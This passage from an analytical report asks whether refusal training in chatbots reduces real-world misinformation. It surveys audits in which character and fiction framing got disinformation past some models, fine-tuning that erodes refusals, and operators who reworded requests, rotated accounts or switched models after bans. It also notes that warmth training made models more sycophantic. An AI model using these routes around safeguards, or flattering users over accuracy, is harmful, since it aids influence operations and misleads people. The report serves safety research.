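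GPT-4o complied more often when these requests named an audience, and even a small increase is a failure by some developers' standards. OpenAI's 2025 rule against political content aimed at particular groups, for example, would make many of the requests less acceptable once they named an audience. A dataset could address this by including the same false claim with and without a target audience. It could also include an honest leaflet for pensioners as a benign counterpart, if the developer's policy allows one.

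Refusals were also most common for stories about religion, health and crime, and least common for those about justice and the economy. All of these models were available by December 2024, so the percentages are dated, but the ranking would still help a dataset builder decide which topics to add.

### The same request in different words

Anyone can reword a request without knowing another language. In their November 2025 audit of six chatbots, Modi and colleagues made 30 direct requests for health disinformation, 30 that asked the chatbot to play a character and 30 that asked for fiction. The table shows how many produced disinformation.

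| Chatbot | Direct | Character | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Copilot | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Meta AI | 14 | 28 | 24 |
| Grok | 19 | 10 | 25 |

A test with only direct requests would have ranked Gemini equal to Claude and ChatGPT. Gemini must have been able to recognise the false claims, but its decision to refuse did not carry over to the other kinds of request. Claude and ChatGPT resisted all three kinds, which is good evidence that protection can survive such rewording. These results are not evidence about new claims, because all six topics were familiar hoaxes, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism.

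Protection can also weaken from one version of a product to the next. In a 2023 test of the same kind, Copilot refused every direct request for health disinformation. Two years later, with a newer model, it complied with almost half.

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, got much worse results. They tested seven models from DeepSeek and OpenAI, some of them through both ChatGPT and Copilot. A reasoning version of GPT-4o, used through Copilot, was the most resistant but still produced disinformation in 35 of 50 cases. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 49 and DeepSeek-V3 in all 50. The models were also more resistant through Copilot than through ChatGPT, the opposite of what Modi and colleagues found.

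Timing explains part of the difference. The DeepSeek study appeared in November 2026, but its tests date from February and March 2025, about nine months before the other audit, and covered older models. They also used business versions of ChatGPT and Copilot, which may have had different filters.

The two teams counted differently too. Modi and colleagues scored each request separately, while Yang and colleagues made up to four attempts per case and counted a failure if any of them worked. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is

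1 − (1 − *p*)⁴.

With *p* = 26%, this comes to 70%, so the same model could score 26% under one method and 70% under the other. In the actual test, Copilot complied with the first, direct request in 19 of the 50 cases (38%), which is not far from its 47% in the later audit.

The claims also differed. Yang and colleagues used one claim for each of 14 medical specialties, so the 50 cases involved only 14 claims. Some of these, such as the claim that drinking coffee is bad for the heart, are not clearly true or false. A model that agreed to argue for that claim might not be doing anything wrong, and training it to refuse would teach it to over-refuse.

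### What later training can undo

All of these tests were run on models as their developers released them. Many businesses then fine-tune a model on their own data, for instance to answer customers in the company's style, and this can weaken the original safety training even if nobody intends it.

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises an early demonstration in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on only ten harmful examples made both models answer most harmful requests, including kinds the examples did not cover. Fine-tuning on popular datasets with no harmful content also weakened the models' refusals, though less severely. GPT-3.5's refusals weakened even though customers could train it only through OpenAI's own service.

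Training on ordinary business data probably makes a model more compliant in the same way that training on refusals makes it refuse more widely, since almost all of those data are requests that someone answered. The control models that Kanaan and colleagues trained only on genuine notices became more compliant with attackers, which is consistent with this explanation.

These models are old, but the problem has persisted. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after harmless training, a model may still represent a request internally as harmful but no longer refuse it. The failures in lower-resource languages looked much the same.

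Later training can reduce accuracy without affecting refusals. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the replies in real chatbot conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, then fine-tuned five models on them. The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals on average, and 5.4 points more often on a test of conspiracy theories and disinformation. When users stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. The warm models still refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals.

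The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, direct replies, to check whether fine-tuning in general had caused the drop in accuracy. Those models were about as accurate as the originals or better, so the warm style itself seems to have made the models less likely to contradict people.

A company that trained a chatbot to be warmer and checked only its refusals would have found nothing wrong. Warmth training may be especially likely to weaken what correction datasets teach, because a correction contradicts the user, but no one seems to have tested this. The study's July 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, argued that AI oversight concentrates on tests before release and needs to deal better with later customisation.

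### Models that anyone can download

A company that hosts its own model can inspect the data customers use for fine-tuning, test the customised model and withdraw it if problems appear. Inspection is imperfect because examples with no openly harmful content can also break the model's refusals, according to Stanford HAI. A developer that has published a model's weights (its parameters) can no longer make even these checks.

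Altering a model can remove much of its protection. Meta's version of Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful answers to 3% of Krasnodębska and colleagues' test requests, averaged over the 12 languages. The altered version they started from, which anyone can download, gave harmful answers to 68%. Training it on their full dataset reduced this to 0.5%, so restoring refusals was also quite practical.

This makes mitigation datasets useful to honest organisations that adapt downloadable models. A newspaper could fine-tune a model on its archive, train it again on a mitigation dataset that includes benign counterparts, and test it on both harmful and benign requests before staff use it. A propagandist has no reason to do this. The operators of the pro-Russian news sites that Icard and colleagues studied, for example, could have chosen an altered version of Llama if refusals had hindered them.

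Developers also can't correct copies that people have already downloaded. If a claim labelled false turns out to be an open question, as the laboratory origin of COVID-19 did in 2021, a company can retrain the model behind its own chatbot within weeks. Downloaded copies will keep refusing to discuss the claim until their users replace or retrain them.

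## Whether refusals reduce misinformation in the world

Propagandists can get around refusals by using an altered model, rewording the request or going to another company. A better score on a misuse test therefore means less misinformation in the world only if four things are true:

1. People who run influence operations use models that have had this training.
2. Refusals cost them time or make their output worse.
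3. They have no easy substitute.
4. The amount of text they can produce limits what they achieve.

These premises multiply, so one weak premise is enough to make the whole effect small. Suppose a share *u* of an operation's text would come from protected models, and those models refuse a share *r* of it even after the operator rewords the requests. The operator gets a share *s* of the refused text somewhere else. If each 1% cut in text reduces the number of times people see the operation's content by *e*%, exposure falls by roughly

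*u* × *r* × (1 − *s*) × *e*.

With invented values of *u* = 50%, *r* = 60%, *s* = 90% and *e* = 0.2, exposure falls by 0.6%. If a new dataset raised *r* to 90%, exposure would still fall by only 0.9%. If *r* stayed at 60% but operators could replace only half of the refused text (*s* = 50%), exposure would fall by 3%. The formula leaves out delays and losses of quality, and nobody seems to have measured any of its four terms in a real operation.

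### Who uses protected models

The best evidence that propagandists use commercial chatbots comes from the companies that ban their accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations using Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included state media staff, Iranian propaganda institutions, a French advertising agency and a lone supporter of a Bangladeshi party. OpenAI described four more covert operations in February 2026.

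A dataset of requests for false stories would not include much of what these operators asked for. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. A Turkish company used it to program dashboards for managing fake accounts. A Kenyan operator asked it for batches of 50 tweets that had to look like spontaneous opinion, many of them praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices.

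The companies chose these cases because they were notable, and neither reports what share of all influence operations use its models. Even for the Russian state media outlets whose staff used Claude, Anthropic could not determine how much of their output involved it. The share *u* is clearly above zero, but little more is known about it.

### What operators did after a refusal

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. The plan included fake accounts complaining about the cost of living, emails to politicians from invented foreign residents, and accusations that Takaichi had far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped sending requests for a while.

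At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report included five of the plan's six themes. OpenAI then found one of the campaign's hashtags on several websites, alongside memes that its models did not appear to have made.

The refusal did not stop the campaign, and it is hard to tell whether the refusal delayed or weakened it. The posts did badly. By late November, none of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. However, the user reported that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, which seems a better explanation for the low numbers than the lack of ChatGPT's advice. The same unit's other work did little better. By its own count, fewer than 150 of its more than 50,000 posts on Western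 platforms had received more than 300 shares or comments.

Operators using Claude often changed the request when it objected. A Turkish company was building an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia, and Claude identified one of its dossiers as material for political defamation. The operator negotiated milder wording and carried on. In a case involving the Central African Republic, the operator wanted to name real people as militants to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused to help, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. That refusal may have done some good, since a vague accusation is less dangerous to any particular person than one that names them.

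These cases probably make refusals look less effective than they are, because a person who gives up after one refusal leaves little for investigators to find and would not make a notable case study.

*VEX-Bench* gives a rough estimate of the cost of getting around a refusal. It tested seven recent models by requesting false or misleading articles using seven methods. When asked to invent a story, the models complied with direct requests 32% of the time, and 99.5% of the time with the most effective published technique. The average article cost 0.77 US cents to generate with a direct request and 2.83 cents with that technique. Even this small difference is probably too high, because the technique also worked on more expensive models, which raised its average cost, and the figure for direct requests leaves out failed attempts. However, the estimate does not include the work of finding and setting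 up such a technique, which takes some skill.

Refusals may therefore be most effective against people with few skills and little money. The Bangladeshi operator worked alone and used Claude to write at least 300 false stories for livestreams aimed at rural viewers with limited literacy. Anthropic does not mention any refusals in this case, so training on similar requests in Bengali might have helped. But the operator was skilled enough to write a program that automated the requests and to rotate through 29 Claude accounts, and could have switched the program to another company's model by changing a few lines.

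### How easily operators can switch

The pro-Russian network of 84 French websites is the best-documented case of propagandists apparently avoiding commercial chatbots. Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, concluded that the operators ran "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 on their own machines. It named three likely models, two of which other people had already modified to remove refusals.

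Icard and colleagues tested this attribution by having seven models rewrite both the propaganda and ordinary French news. The test assumes that a model changes less when it rewrites machine-written text, because the text already resembles what it would produce. They scored the similarity between an original and its rewrite as

1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer text).

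All three suspected models changed the propaganda less than the news, as Insikt Group's theory predicted. But so did two unsuspected Mistral models, one of which showed the largest difference. Google's Gemma changed the propaganda more, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference. The test therefore supports the theory that the operators used Llama 3, but doesn't single out that model. It also can't rule out a commercial chatbot, because all seven models tested were downloadable. The evidence that the operators ran their own models comes mainly from Insikt Group.

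The operators do not seem to have needed a very good model. Another model flagged 238 of the 2,646 articles (9%) for text that should not have been there, such as stray English, a claim to be an expert with over 30 years of experience, or a comment on the writer's own instructions. Icard and colleagues did not check these flags against human labels, so the count is approximate. Still, an operator who publishes articles in this state would lose little by switching from the best commercial model to a small one that runs on a gaming computer.

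Operators can also turn to unaltered downloadable models, some of which, such as Ministral 14B, rarely refuse propaganda requests. Operators combine commercial services too. OpenAI found that someone writing pro-Russian articles for African websites had asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator through a tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to its platform after an earlier ban. The Chinese user claimed that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own computers, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

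If these substitutes were as good, however, operators would have no reason to use Claude or ChatGPT. The Iranian operators used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location to get access to Claude, which Anthropic blocks in Iran. People rarely go to this much trouble for something they can easily get elsewhere. The operators may have wanted better writing in certain languages or help with complicated planning, or found Claude more convenient. Whatever the reason, refusals from these models would probably have hindered them somewhat.

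### Models that run a whole campaign

The best models may have a larger advantage at running a campaign than at writing articles. Anthropic tests this by giving Claude simulated social media platforms and tools for creating or buying accounts, posting and tracking results. Claude has to run a campaign for several simulated weeks while the platforms ban its accounts and limit how often it can post. In one scenario it tries to depress turnout for a candidate, and in the other it tries to inflame divisions between social groups.

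Anthropic measures ability using "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less of the training that teaches them to refuse. The table shows their median scores over eight attempts at the hardest level, as reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
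| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, its upper danger threshold. A model passes this threshold if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, win people's trust and change their beliefs for the long term without their noticing. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model was close to the highest possible score and Claude simulated its targets. Researchers can use simulated voters to test whether a campaign is well organised, but not whether real voters would believe it.

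The scores are also hard to interpret. In July, Anthropic judged the helpful-only Opus 5 to be "well below" the ability needed for an autonomous operation, but in the table it scores only 2.5 points below Mythos 5.1 on polarisation. Either the last few points represent a large difference in ability, or the test does not distinguish well between strong models.

Safety training made a large difference in this test. The fully trained Opus 5 continued to refuse, according to its system card. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with an earlier version of the simulation, and *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a web summary of the results, gives figures for both the helpful-only and the fully trained model. The helpful-only model met 59.5% of the 70 success criteria for voter suppression and 42.1% for polarisation. The fully trained model refused from the start and met almost none.

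But the simulation's requests openly break Anthropic's rules, while real operators split the work into pieces, many of which looked like ordinary editing or programming. A more realistic test would break the same campaign into separate requests and measure how much of it the fully trained model completed. It would also include the best downloadable models, because otherwise the scores don't show how much an operator would lose by switching to one of them.

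### Whether the supply of text matters

Even a refusal that an operator could not get around would achieve little if the operator already had more text than people would read. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, partly because the internet already holds far more misinformation than anyone reads. Most people see little of it, and those who see a lot tend to look for it. On this view, demand and attention limit misinformation, and cheaper text increases neither. They were also sceptical that better quality or personalisation would change much, because producers could already make convincing fakes and a tailored message still has to reach its target.

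The threat reports mostly support the view that a post's reach depends more on the account that shares it than on its wording. In one case, a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample and their wording differed, but wording is unlikely to explain most of a gap that large.

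Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (one community on one platform) to 6. A rating of 4 means the content reached mainstream media.

| Operation | Output | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan pro-government tweets | Batches of 50 tweets | None found outside its own network | 1 |
| French agency's fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little sign of real readers | 2 |
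| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No sign of real communities | 2 |
| Bangladeshi fake news | At least 300 false stories | Videos on several channels, no sign of wider reach | 3 |
| Rybar | Posts and comments in several languages | Main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers | 3 |
| Pro-Russian articles about Africa | Long articles, many by an invented academic | Published by African news sites | 4 |
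| Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts | Broadcast on an established radio station | 4 |

The French agency wrote thousands of articles, but hardly anyone read them. The operations rated 4 got their content into outlets that already had an audience. The scale measures how far content spread, so a high rating does not mean that anyone changed their mind.

Generated text is also a tiny part of what a serious operation costs. At the average price in *VEX-Bench*, 1.45 cents per article, the French agency's 8,913 articles would have cost about $130, while a Rybar proposal for a campaign in Africa had an annual budget of up to $600,000. Producing the agency's articles without a model would have been expensive, since at an hour per article they would have taken about five years of full-time work. Refusals could bring back that cost only if every usable model refused, so whether they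 reduce the supply of misinformation depends heavily on whether operators can switch to another model.

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with persuasive chatbots are the strongest evidence against Simon and colleagues, because few propagandists could pay people to hold so many conversations. At least one operation has tried something similar. Anthropic found people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group who had cloned a real activist's Telegram account. They had Claude study about 8,400 of the activist's posts and then hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

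Even so, the people in the experiments had agreed to take part. Most people can ignore a message from a stranger, which may be why the operators impersonated someone their targets knew. Conversation makes an operator more persuasive, but the operator first has to find people who will listen.

A large supply of text could also do harm without persuading anyone, by wasting fact-checkers' time. *VEX-Bench* estimates this burden using 5,880 requested articles on 60 topics. Checking an article with an AI agent that searched the web cost 17.86 cents on average, about 12 times as much as writing one. The ratio was 3.6 for articles from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 169 for those from Grok 4.1 Fast, mostly because the models' writing costs differed. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote the article, so if refusals pushed an operator towards a cheaper model, fact-checkers would be no better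 off.

Some of the articles were also hard to check, however much effort went into it, because they attributed invented findings to real institutions such as the US Federal Reserve. But the study did not observe any newsrooms, and fact-checkers can ignore an article that nobody has read. The burden of checking is probably heavier for social media platforms, which have to screen posts before they know which ones will spread.

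Simon and colleagues seem to have been largely right about ordinary posts and articles. Text written for search engines may be an exception. The French agency designed its articles to raise its sites' search rankings, and if that had worked, the sheer number of articles would have brought in readers.

### What a study of real-world effects would need

A developer can easily count the requests its model refuses. To find out whether those refusals reduce misinformation, researchers would have to measure what the people running an influence campaign published afterwards, including anything they wrote by hand or with another model. They would also need to know how long that material took to produce, how many real people saw it and how many believed it. Only social media platforms have good data on views, and they would have to separate real users from the campaign's fake accounts.

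It is harder to know what would have happened without the refusals. A developer could introduce new training in some languages before others, choosing the order at random, and compare influence operations in the two groups. But such a study would probably detect only a huge effect, because the two threat reports describe just 13 operations in total, and a single post from a popular account can get more views than thousands of others combined.

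An experiment with people playing the operators would be more practical. Researchers could recruit people with marketing experience, give them a propaganda brief and randomly assign them a model with or without training on a mitigation dataset. Participants could also use any other tool, including downloadable models. The researchers could compare how many hours each group needed and test the finished articles on volunteers, who would be told afterwards that the articles were false. This would show how much time refusals add and how easily participants switch to other tools, but not whether the articles would have found an audience. Other participants could use the same two models for an honest campaign, which would show how much the training interferes with legitimate work.
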